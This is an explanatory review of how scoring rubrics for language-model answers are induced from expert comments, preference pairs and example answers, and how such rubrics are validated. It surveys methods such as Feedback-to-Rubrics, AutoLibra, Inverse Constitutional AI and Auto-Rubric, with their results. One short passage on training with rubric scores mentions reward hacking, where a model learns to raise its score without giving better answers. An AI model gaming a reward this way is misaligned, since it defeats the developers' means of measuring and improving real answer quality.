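# Inducing evaluation rubrics from expert annotations and teacher models, and validating the criteria

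## What a scoring rubric is and what it means to induce one

A scoring rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with a weight showing how much each criterion counts. Rubrics come from education, where they help teachers mark essays consistently. Developers of large language models now also use them to score answers that no program can check against a known solution. Writing a good rubric takes an expert's time, so developers increasingly infer one from existing evidence, such as comments on drafts, choices between two answers, or examples of good answers. This process is called rubric induction.

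A program can mark an arithmetic problem by comparing the result with the right answer, but legal advice has no such answer to compare with. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 questions from professionals in law and finance for *PRBench*. A good reply to one of the legal questions has to state the law correctly, apply it to the client's facts and be open about what remains uncertain, and a reply can do well on one of these and badly on another. The real test of a research proposal would be to run the experiments, which is slow and expensive, as Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. Medical advice depends on the patient's history and the setting, and competent doctors disagree about it.

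A rubric breaks the judgment of an answer into parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured set of explicit, separate criteria that can each be checked independently. A single overall mark from a person or a model doesn't show which part of the answer failed. Another alternative is to train a model to predict people's preferences, but such models tend to pick up on superficial features like length and formatting (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards*).

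### How a judge turns a rubric into a score

The judge is usually a language model. In the set-up that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend in *Autorubric*, it receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" with a short explanation. A fresh call handles the next criterion, so that a good impression on one point doesn't spill over into the others. The standard score is then the sum of weight times verdict, divided by the sum of the weights:

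score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight puts every score between 0 and 1, so scores remain comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

A parent might write that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C and ask what to do. Reply A urges a doctor's visit today, but it is full of medical jargon and doesn't mention giving medicine. Reply B suggests waiting until morning, but it is easy to read and warns against giving medicine without advice.

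| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today | 5 | met | unmet |
| Warns against giving fever medicine before a doctor advises on it | 3 | unmet | met |
| Uses words that a lay reader understands | 1 | unmet | met |
| Score | 9 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

A scores higher, although B meets twice as many criteria. With equal weights, B would score two thirds and A one third. The choice of weights is therefore also a medical judgment that seeing a doctor today matters more than the other two criteria combined.

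Many rubrics also penalise faults. In *PRBench*, experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10. When a rubric has negative weights, Rao and Callison-Burch add up the weights of the criteria a reply meets, divide by the sum of the positive weights only, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If the rubric above had a fourth criterion, "recommends aspirin", with weight −4, and Reply A did recommend it, A's score would fall to (5 − 4)/9, or 0.11.

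Some developers ask the judge for an overall rating instead of calculating one from its verdicts on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with importance labels instead of numbers, and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This gave the strongest results overall in their experiments. However, nobody can trace the rating back to particular verdicts, which is a serious drawback for anyone trying to find out what a rubric measures.

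### One rubric for many prompts, or one for each

A rubric can be reusable across many prompts in a domain or specific to a single prompt. The criterion "Uses words that a lay reader understands" would suit almost any medical reply to a patient, while the one about seeing a doctor today is specific to this baby's fever. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the two types as ends of one scale, with domain-level rubrics in between.

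Expert rubrics in medicine tend to be highly specific. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases and 75,000 criteria, roughly 42% of the criteria occur in only one case. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used physicians' rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. It applied 41,180 criteria, each in a separate request to the judge. Of these, 35,028 were each specific to a single conversation and 6,152 were shared.

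Generic criteria apply to many prompts but can be less effective than prompt-specific ones. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with one fixed list for every prompt, the models did worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They attributed this to requirements and common errors that a generic list misses. Some developers combine the two kinds of criteria. Goel and colleagues score a research plan on ten criteria specific to its goal, and count a criterion as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also violates none of seven general guidelines.

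Whether a rubric is reusable or prompt-specific determines how much evidence is available for inducing it. A reusable rubric can draw on judgments from hundreds of prompts and can be tested on new ones. A prompt-specific rubric often rests on a single answer or a single pair of answers, and it can be tested directly only on more answers to the same prompt.

### Scoring answers and training on the score

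A developer may use rubric scores only to compare systems, or may also use them to train a model. Training on the scores is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to produce more answers like those with higher rewards. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each prompt. A judge scored the answers against the rubric, and the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) adjusted the model according to how each answer's score compared with the rest of its group. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best variant achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating.

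A rubric used to train a model has to be better than one used only to compare models. A missing criterion may do little harm in a comparison, but training reinforces whatever raises the score, so a model can learn to score higher without giving better answers (reward hacking).

### Why people induce rubrics

Each criterion in HealthBench consists of a text and a positive or negative point value, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 medical dialogues. The physicians worked across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Few organisations can write criteria by hand on this scale for every new domain.

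An expert's first draft of a rubric does not always work either. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, asked 20 clinicians to write rubrics for notes that an AI system had drafted from patient visits. Each clinician first picked the best and the worst of several notes for a case. An automated judge then used the rubric to score the notes in three runs, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 passed, so nearly half did not reliably reproduce their own author's ranking. Rubrics generated by a language model cost about a thousandth as much as the clinicians' rubrics.

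Besides the cost, experts often can't say in advance what they want. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, describe the criteria that matter in practice as often tacit and undocumented. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed this difficulty among people building automatic checks for model outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to start grading to work out what their criteria were, and several added new ones when they came across a kind of bad output they hadn't seen before. The paper calls this criteria drift.

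A developer could instead ask a language model to write the rubric from the prompt alone. This takes little effort, but *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that judges chose the preferred answer 27 percentage points more often with human rubrics than with model-written ones. Induction is a compromise between these two options. The expert supplies judgments, which are easy to give, and a model turns them into a written rubric.

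### The general procedure

Most methods follow the same steps, whatever evidence they start from. The developer collects the evidence and sets part of it aside for testing. A language model then looks at one piece at a time, such as two answers and a label for the better one, and proposes criteria that would explain it. The resulting list is long and repetitive. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) shortens it by grouping criteria of similar meaning and keeping one from each group. It then checks how often each remaining criterion points to the answer that the annotator chose, and drops those that don't help predict that choice or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs.

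The next step is to weight the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had the generating model label each criterion, then converted the labels to numbers: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. More elaborate schemes seem to help little. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of combining the verdicts on the same criteria and found that accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points. The last step is to test the rubric on the judgments set aside at the start. Some methods use the failures to revise the criteria, then repeat the process.

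What the procedure can find depends on the evidence that goes in, which comes in three main kinds.

Comments are the annotations closest to explicit criteria. They show which concerns an expert raises, where, and in how much detail, and Yoshida and colleagues base their method on this information. But experts may never comment on a requirement that every draft meets, and their comments rarely show how much weight each point should have relative to others.

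Choices between two answers are plentiful, and each one reflects an expert's overall judgment, including trade-offs, but they come without reasons. If the preferred answer is more accurate, longer and more polite than the other, any of those three differences could explain the choice.

Example answers from an expert or a stronger "teacher" model show content that nobody would think to mention in a comment. But a reader can't tell from a single good answer which features make it good and which are habits of its author, and there may be other good ways to respond.

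### Measures of agreement

Later sections rely on a few statistics. One is accuracy on preference pairs, the share of pairs in which a judge using the rubric picks the answer that the human preferred. Guessing gives 50%.

Kappa measures how often two raters give the same verdict, corrected for chance. It equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The correction can be large. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models apply the same expert rubrics to research reports, the judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53 because they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale. Alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters.

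Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of answers. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that both sets put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the answers' positions in the two rankings. Both run from −1 to 1.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much experts agree with each other. For *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.605 between the judge model GPT-4.1 and experts, and 0.589 between one expert and another, so the judge agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other. *iRULER* (2026), a study of rubrics for revising essays, reports a less favorable result for essay content, with an alpha of 0.80 among the human raters but a weighted kappa of 0.53 between the model and the experts. Experts' own rubrics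 can also differ widely. In the later experiments of Shah and colleagues, two clinicians' rubrics for the same case ranked the AI's notes with a tau of about 0.4, which means that, ignoring ties, they put roughly 70% of pairs in the same order.

### Right verdicts on the wrong grounds

The central difficulty with induced rubrics is that one can look sensible and score answers well while relying on different reasons from the expert's. A rubric can also have one of these qualities without the other. Qian and colleagues selected some criteria only by whether they separated sample answers and whether different judges applied them with the same verdicts. These criteria separated answers best, but 17.84% of them were not valid requirements of the task. Asking the generating model for valid, discriminating and stable criteria barely changed how the criteria behaved in use. Filtering for validity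 first and then selecting on behaviour gave the highest accuracy, but the lead over the plain method was under two points on 750 pairs, which is too small to rely on.

A judge can also agree with a human when the rubric contributed nothing to the verdict. Without weights, the rubric in the fever example does not settle which reply is better, because each meets at least one criterion that the other misses, but a judge will still pick a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports tests in which judge models without a reasoning step resolved such conflicts by majority, a rule that was not in the rubric. By that rule Reply B wins, two criteria to one. If a human happened to prefer B for its friendly tone, the judge and the human would agree, and the match would count as evidence for the rubric.

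Findeis and colleagues, who induce criteria from annotators' choices, concede that several different sets of criteria may explain the same choices equally well, and that their method cannot establish which of them, if any, the annotators used. Some of the sets it induced from ordinary human preferences included a criterion favouring verbose or redundant answers. The annotators had probably not followed such a rule consciously, but it fitted their choices well enough for the method to keep it.

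## Learning criteria from experts' written comments

When a reviewer writes "Citation needed!" beside a sentence, the comment is a requirement and the sentence is an example of where it applies. Neither gives the general rule for when a sentence needs a citation, and many other sentences in the same document have no citation and don't need one. Methods that learn from comments try to infer the rule from many such examples.

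Yoshida and colleagues named this problem Feedback-to-Rubrics. The input is a set of documents with comments on particular passages, which universities and companies often already have from supervising students or training staff. The output is one reusable rubric.

### Using a rubric to predict comments

In the method's first step, a language model reads the training documents with their comments and writes an initial guess at the rubric. The model is instructed to work out what prompted each comment, what else the reviewer could have criticised at the same spot, and why the reviewer chose this point instead.

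A model then receives a document, a marked passage and the rubric, predicts the reviewer's comment, and lists the criteria it used. Another model call compares the prediction with the real comment and scores the match from 0 to 10. Differences in wording don't lower the score if both comments raise the same concern at a similar level of detail.

In one research proposal, the author wrote that the planned method needed a lot of computing power. The reviewer asked whether that was true only of training the model and not of using it. The predicted comment praised the author for admitting the constraint, and scored 3. In another case, the reviewer complained that the proposal never stated its research question, which made the methods hard to assess. The predicted comment asked for explicit research questions, and scored 8.

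In the last step, a model revises the rubric. For each passage, it receives the real comment, the prediction, the score with an explanation, and the criteria behind the prediction. If the prediction relied on the citation criterion but the reviewer had objected to a confusing phrase, the model can narrow that criterion and leave the others unchanged. It can also add a criterion for a concern the rubric lacks, split one that is too broad, or merge duplicates. The next round of predictions uses the revised rubric.

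Each criterion has four parts. This is how they look in the final criterion on citations for research proposals:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| When it applies | The text states a specific fact, or mentions existing systems, studies or frameworks, and gives no source |
| What to say | Point out the missing reference or ask for one |
| Boundaries | Don't use it for general introductory remarks or for unclear phrasing |
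| Examples | A passage on surgeons using Microsoft HoloLens, with the comment "Citation needed!" |

The boundaries are there because several criteria may seem to fit the same passage. The first version of this criterion did not exclude unclear phrasing. That exclusion and a separate criterion for unclear wording were added during refinement.

The examples also let a reader check whether the model interpreted the comments correctly, and sometimes it didn't. One example under the citation criterion is a passage that already cites two sources. The reviewer had commented that the proposal strayed from its topic. This example remained in the rubric from the first version to the final one.

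### From five criteria to nine

The first rubric for research proposals had five criteria, all describing faults: missing citations, unscientific tone, research questions that are too broad, theories that the author names but doesn't explain, and vague methods. The final rubric had nine. Three of the new criteria cover content in the wrong section, unclear or ungrammatical wording, and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and the fourth is for praise. Refinement also widened some of the original criteria. For example, the one on methods now covers whether the plan is feasible and answers the research questions.

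The added criteria vary in quality. Thesis supervisors will recognise the one on literature reviews, but the rubric supports it with only one example. The criterion for praise covers well-put limitations, helpful footnotes, proper handling of a research question and good descriptions of a target group, which have little in common beyond the reviewer's approval. The model could assign weights from −10 to 10, but it gave every fault −1 and praise +1, so a missing verb counts as much as a research question that no student could answer.

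The proposals come from a bachelor's course in Darmstadt that Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) document in *Exposía*. Instructors on the course grade proposals with 36 criteria of their own, which can be roughly compared with the induced rubric. The induced rubric penalises marketing language such as "groundbreaking", which none of the 36 criteria mentions. This is the kind of unwritten standard that the method is supposed to find. But four of the instructors' criteria concern the project schedule, which the induced rubric doesn't mention, so a proposal without a schedule would lose no points for it.

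One likely reason is that the students' schedules were good. Zyska and colleagues report that first drafts in the course's first year earned an average of 4.15 out of 5 points for the schedule, so the reviewer may have had little to criticize.

### How much the rubrics improve prediction

Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks. Refinement ran for ten rounds. They split each dataset by document, with 60% for learning, 20% for choosing the best round and 20% for the final test, so that comments on the same document never appeared in more than one part. For comparison, they gave a model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric. The last column below averages their scores for the seven tasks with synthetic comments.

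| Mean score, 0 to 10 | All nine tasks | Research proposals | Essays | Seven synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.16 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.97 | 3.05 | 8.39 | 3.48 |
| First rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.31 |
| Rubric after full refinement | 4.93 | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.60 |

Across all nine tasks, the refined rubric raises the score by about two points compared with using no rubric. Most of that gain comes from the first rubric, and the ten rounds of refinement add only 0.27. When refinement did not trace each mismatch to the criteria behind it, the score was 4.78, about 0.15 points lower than with tracing. In education and materials science, the refined rubric did slightly worse than the first one.

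The gains are much smaller where people wrote the comments. On language learners' essays, the rubric adds 0.73 points to a score that was already high, well beyond the variation between repeated runs. On research proposals, the most realistic of the nine tasks, the evidence that the rubric helps is weak. It adds 0.42 points, but the scores without a rubric had a standard deviation of 0.57 between runs. There were also only twelve proposals, split into seven for learning, two for selection and three for the test. All five runs used the same split, so the standard deviation doesn't include the effect of testing on different proposals.

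In the seven synthetic tasks, the comments come from a model. For medical chats, a model wrote replies that met half of a sample of HealthBench's criteria and violated the other half, and then commented on the violations. The other six tasks use ExpertLongBench, a benchmark of long professional writing tasks with one expert rubric per domain. A Gemini model wrote the documents and then commented on them based on the expert rubric. Each task therefore tests whether the method can recover the criteria used to generate the comments. This is useful because the right answer is known, which it never is with ordinary reviewers. But it is also easier, because comments that follow a checklist avoid the problems of human reviewers, who get tired, repeat favourite complaints and overlook things.

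Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics and predictions in the main experiments and also scored the matches, so it might have favoured its own style. To check this, Yoshida and colleagues had DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4 make the predictions in three domains, with Gemini still scoring. The best rubrics raised the average score from 2.16 to 3.69 with DeepSeek and from 2.12 to 3.52 with GPT-5.4, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the gain. The paper acknowledges that it is still unknown whether people would give similar scores.

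### Coverage and precision by domain

The six ExpertLongBench domains have expert rubrics, so Yoshida and colleagues could also compare the criteria with those rubrics directly. A model scored coverage and precision from 0 to 10, so these figures are ratings, not the proportions these terms usually mean.

| Domain | Coverage, first → refined | Precision, first → refined |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 9.60 → 10.00 | 10.00 → 10.00 |
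| Chemistry | 8.96 → 9.80 | 5.28 → 6.32 |
| Cybersecurity | 9.88 → 9.96 | 8.56 → 7.50 |
| Education | 10.00 → 10.00 | 8.96 → 8.24 |
| Health | 3.00 → 6.80 | 7.40 → 7.24 |
| Materials science | 7.00 → 8.86 | 7.72 → 7.52 |
| Average | 8.07 → 9.24 | 7.99 → 7.80 |

Refinement helped most where the first rubric had large gaps. The health domain alone accounts for more than half of the total gain in coverage. In cybersecurity and education, the first rubric already covered nearly everything, so refinement could add little. Precision fell in both domains, and so did the harmonic mean of coverage and precision. A developer could reasonably stop refining once coverage is high, but real comments usually come without an expert rubric to measure coverage against.

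Good coverage doesn't guarantee good predictions. The refined biology rubric has perfect ratings for coverage and precision but scores 2.75 out of 10 at predicting comments. In materials science, refinement raised coverage by almost two points while prediction got slightly worse. A rubric can list everything a reviewer cares about without indicating which of those concerns the reviewer will raise about a particular passage. A low prediction score is therefore poor evidence that criteria are missing, and the biology rubric might be adequate for grading.

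Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics help a model revise text. The model revised deliberately poor drafts over three rounds, and the researchers counted how many more of the expert criteria each draft met afterwards. Drafts gained an average of 3.41 criteria without a rubric, 4.03 with the first rubric and 4.30 with the refined one. In education, rubrics made almost no difference (0.84 without one, 0.78 with the refined one).

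### Feedback on whole tasks and conversations

Many comments aren't attached to a passage. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) uses such comments to evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as finding a product on a website. A person reads the record of one attempt and writes short feedback, such as "If you find that the button is disabled, don't click it again". This takes less than five minutes.

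A model splits the feedback into separate points, links each one to something the agent did, and marks it as positive or negative. A second model groups similar points into metrics, which serve as rubric criteria. Each metric has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. Without the examples, coverage fell by up to 30%. Zhu and colleagues first tried grouping the points with a standard clustering algorithm, but it mostly sorted them by task rather than by behaviour.

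Zhu and colleagues generate 20 sets of metrics and have a judge rate each attempt as good or bad on every metric that applies to it. Coverage is the share of the points in people's feedback that match one of these ratings. The judge must reach the same verdict as the person, so this test is stricter than checking whether the rubric mentions a concern. From the sets within one percentage point of the best coverage, they pick the one with the fewest ratings that no person had mentioned. Coverage ranged from 60% for simulated social conversations to 88% for two sets of web tasks, and was less than five percentage points lower on feedback that wasn't used to induce the metrics.

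People also checked samples of the intermediate steps and fully agreed with 95% of the links between feedback and behaviour, 92% of the judge's ratings and 90% of the matches. They didn't check the grouping, since sorting more than 400 points by hand would have taken too long. The larger weakness is that five of the paper's authors wrote the feedback for all but one of the datasets, so the metrics mostly reflect what a few AI researchers noticed.

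An earlier method, from *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024), learned criteria from what users said in Bing Copilot chats where they had clicked "like" or "dislike". For each chat, GPT-4 listed up to three ways in which the user's messages showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condensed these lists in batches into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. To score a new chat, GPT-4 rates each sign that is present from 1 to 10. The score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

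With rubrics learned from 0.8% of 50,000 chats, this method predicted the user's click with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4 without a learned rubric. The Copilot rubric did not transfer well to three other kinds of dialogue, including booking and film recommendation. Rubrics learned from each kind scored 9% to 21% higher on a combined measure of precision and recall.

These criteria describe the user's behaviour, not the quality of the answer. Thanking the system signals satisfaction, and rephrasing a question signals dissatisfaction. Such a rubric can't grade an answer before the user has replied, and a user may thank the system for a wrong answer. Later work has kept the basic idea. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reports better results on three benchmarks with strategies written by a model. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive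 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that methods of this kind often pool all users, which tends to suppress minority preferences.

### What silence means

All of these methods learn from written comments, but most passages in a document have none. An expert may leave a passage without comment because they approve of it, missed a problem, thought a problem too minor to mention, had already made the same point, or ran out of time.

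The absence of a comment is weaker evidence of quality when the expert misses more problems. Suppose 30 of 100 passages are flawed, and the expert comments on half of the flawed passages and none of the sound ones. Then 85 passages have no comment, and 15 of those (18%) are flawed. If the expert instead comments on 90% of the flawed passages, 73 have no comment, and only 3 of those (4%) are flawed. Treating uncommented passages as good would therefore mislabel many more flawed passages in the first case, even though the documents are equally good in both.

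Feedback-to-Rubrics does not try to predict where a reviewer will comment, which Yoshida and colleagues leave to future work. The system is always given the passages the reviewer commented on, and only has to predict what the comment was. Uncommented passages don't affect the score. A criterion about vague methods might therefore fit dozens of passages that the reviewer was happy with, and the test would not reveal it. The problem would appear only when a judge applied the rubric to a whole new document and found fault everywhere.

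AutoLibra counts what people left out. In tests with a puzzle game, between 47% and 59% of the judge's ratings matched nothing in the feedback. This is probably because the feedback usually made only one or two points, while the judge could rate an attempt on as many as nine metrics. Errors by the judge can't account for most of it, since people fully agreed with 90% of the ratings they checked for that game. Zhu and colleagues call the unmatched ratings redundant and prefer sets of metrics that produce fewer of them. This in effect treats whatever people didn't mention as unimportant, which is risky when they had only a few minutes to write.

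People are also more likely to write when something is wrong. Lin and colleagues found that users gave positive feedback more often by clicking and negative feedback more often in words. In the first year of the Darmstadt course, reviewers marked 59% of their comments as weaknesses and 18% as strengths. Rubrics learned from comments therefore tend to become lists of faults, like the one for research proposals, where eight of the nine criteria are negative. Under such a rubric, a proposal with very little content can score well because there is less in it to criticize.

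A second reviewer's comments help show whether a passage the first reviewer left unmarked is free of flaws. If the first reviewer marked only half of the flaws that the second one found independently, the first probably catches about half of all flaws, or somewhat fewer, since both will tend to notice the obvious ones. Drafts in the Darmstadt course normally had at least three reviewers, but Yoshida and colleagues used the comments of only one, which removes the best evidence of what that reviewer missed. They had a good reason to use one reviewer, because one person's comments are more likely to follow a single standard. When two instructors graded the same drafts with the same 36 criteria, Zyska and colleagues found an average alpha of only 0.20.

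Developers can also collect the missing information directly. They can ask experts to mark passages as acceptable, so that the data include approvals. And they can add documents that break requirements most authors meet, such as a proposal without a schedule, and see whether the experts object.

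## Learning criteria from choices between two answers

A choice between two answers reflects everything in both, including parts that no reviewer would have commented on. Because the choice comes without a stated reason, methods that learn from choices use a language model to generate a possible reason, then check it against the choices.

### Asking a model what separates two answers

Most of these methods begin with contrastive extraction, in which a model reads a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and proposes criteria that the preferred answer meets better. A model asked to describe a good answer tends to list general virtues such as clarity and completeness, which both answers may have. When Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, asked what makes a good response instead of what distinguishes two responses, the resulting rubrics picked the preferred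 answer 9.3 percentage points less often.

Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, is an early example. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles. The inverse method infers such a list from existing judgments. Findeis and colleagues treat this as a compression problem. They look for at most n criteria that let a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

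After testing each criterion against the choices, the method ranks it by its correct verdicts minus its incorrect ones. A criterion that is right on 30 pairs and wrong on 20 scores 10, so it ranks below one that is right on 15 and wrong on 2, which scores 13. This testing and filtering mattered most of all the steps that Findeis and colleagues tried removing.

Language models can already predict many human preferences, so it is hard to tell whether such a list has captured anything. On ordinary human choices from AlpacaEval, a public set of 648 pairs, GPT-4o did about as well without the induced criteria as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels and induced criteria from 65 of the reversed pairs. On 65 other pairs, GPT-4o matched the reversed labels 27% of the time without the criteria and 66% with them. The criteria must have carried information from the choices,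 because GPT-4o's own preferences mostly disagreed with the reversed labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same criteria, which shows that a low score can also result from the choice of judge model.

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts criteria from a model's reasoning. For 256 pairs of answers, DeepSeek-R1 explains step by step why the preferred answer is better, then turns each explanation into rules. Merging similar rules leaves 1–2% of the original number, and an answer's score is the share of these remaining rules that it satisfies. Because DeepSeek-R1 is given the annotator's choice before it writes the explanation, it may give a plausible reason that the annotator never had.

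The methods of Findeis and colleagues and of Wang and Xiong produce reusable rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses contrastive extraction to write a separate rubric for each prompt. Each rubric contains hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit, and principles, which are qualities the prompt doesn't state, such as sound reasoning. A model can usually find the hard rules in the prompt, so comparing answers is mainly useful for finding principles.

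Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics by having the model that wrote each one use it to judge the same two answers. They keep a rubric only if the model picks the answer labeled as preferred. When a prompt has more than two ranked answers, the model must use the rubric to judge at least half of the possible pairs correctly, and only the correctly judged pairs go into the training data.

This filter removes rubrics that favour the rejected answer, but it is a weak test. A judge that ignored the rubric and guessed would pass half of the rubrics written for a single pair. The filter also can't distinguish the right reason for a choice from another reason that favours the same answer.

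The surviving rubrics are used to train two 8-billion-parameter models. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other to judge answers with it. Together they averaged 70.1% across eight benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best reward model of similar size. Without this training, their base model averaged 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics.

### From thousands of candidates to one rubric

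Extraction produces several candidate criteria per pair. Across all pairs, these add up to far too many for a reusable rubric, and some make sense only for the pair they came from.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method that checks each candidate rubric before adding it to the pool. A model proposes a small rubric for one pair of answers, and a judge uses it to choose between them. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the rubric, up to ten times. Within three to five revisions, more than 90% of judgments matched the label.

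The evidence that checking helps is mixed. On the benchmark RM-Bench, revising without the check did slightly worse than not revising at all (85.8% against 86.1%), while the full loop reached 88.1%. On RewardBench 2, revising without the check did almost as well as the full loop. The loop also does not guard against wrong labels, because with ten attempts a model can probably find some difference that favours either answer.

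The next stage selects a varied subset of the pool. An embedding model turns each criterion into a list of numbers, or vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. Xie and colleagues then measure the variety of a set R with a quantity from information theory called the coding rate:

C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε² |R|) )

Here the columns of E are the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which they set to 0.5. For a single criterion with a vector of length 1, C is ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. Adding a second criterion with an unrelated meaning (a vector at right angles to the first) raises C to ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. Adding an exact copy of the first instead leaves C at about 0.80. The algorithm keeps adding whichever criterion raises C the most, and stops when the gain becomes negligible.

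Xie and colleagues derived their rubric from 70 human-labelled pairs of answers, processed in batches of ten. The gain turned negative at the sixth batch, and the process ended after the seventh. A model then grouped the roughly 60 criteria under five headings.

With this rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2. A reward model built on the same base and trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 78.2%. The comparison makes the 70 pairs look more powerful than they are, because Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% without a rubric. Another reward model of about the same size, from the same developers as the trained one, scored 86.5%. The lead over Inverse Constitutional AI is also small for two of the three judges:

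| Average accuracy on four benchmarks, % | No rubric | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

Nearly all of the larger lead with Qwen3-32B comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. Selecting for variety seems to help, since a random selection from the same pool scored 3.2 points lower on RewardBench 2.

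The early stop shows that further batches of general chat added few new kinds of criteria, but the 70 pairs may still miss things experts care about. For example, a requirement to check for drug interactions may never come up in 70 general conversations. The coding rate also ignores the labels, so a criterion can be selected because it is unlike the others, even if it rarely applies.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) favours criteria that come up often. A language model lists the main differences between the two answers in each pair as candidate criteria and scores both answers on each one. An algorithm groups candidates with similar embeddings, and a language model decides which members of a group to merge. It may merge two criteria only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. "Factual accuracy about biology" and "factual accuracy about SQL" therefore remain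 separate, although they sound alike. The model writes one new criterion for each merged set, and the process repeats.

On UltraFeedback, a large public set of preference pairs, the number of criteria fell as follows:

| Stage | Criteria remaining |
|---|---|
| Initial candidates | 3,151 |
| After the first round of merging | 2,239 |
| After the second round | 1,212 |
| After the third round | 711 |
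| Backed by at least ten of the initial candidates | 40 |
| Final selection for frequency and variety | 20 |

Requiring ten supporting candidates makes the largest proportional cut, removing 671 of the 711 criteria. This filters out many criteria that reflect chance features of a single pair, but it could also remove a criterion for a rare and serious fault, such as a dangerous dose. Inverse Constitutional AI's cut-off for rarely relevant criteria has the same weakness.

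The number of supporting candidates shows how often a criterion separates two answers, but not which answer it favours. Length may separate many pairs even if the longer answer wins only about half of the time. Roy and colleagues therefore later have a judge score the preferred and rejected answers on each of the 40 frequent criteria. They keep a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher in a large enough share of the pairs to which the criterion applies. This step raised accuracy on held-out choices from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four datasets, three judges and two ways of prompting them.

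This step removes criteria without a consistent direction, but it leaves in any bias that annotators share. Findeis and colleagues tested several suspicious criteria on large sets of human choices. One favoured the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own prompts, and 58% in PRISM, which collects choices from people in many countries. A cut-off of 55% would keep this criterion, but 60% would drop it. A criterion favouring numbered lists matched more than 70% of the relevant choices in AlpacaEval and PRISM, so either cut-off would keep it.

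*CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests and revises criteria using only about 30 pairs. One model proposes the criteria and a cheaper model applies each separately. The method keeps accurate criteria, rewrites middling ones and replaces poor ones. A majority vote decides the final verdict. Accuracy was 87.3%, against 76.0% without criteria, but the test included only pairs on which three annotators agreed. The criteria are for rating code and text as training data, so the result may not carry over to answers written for users.

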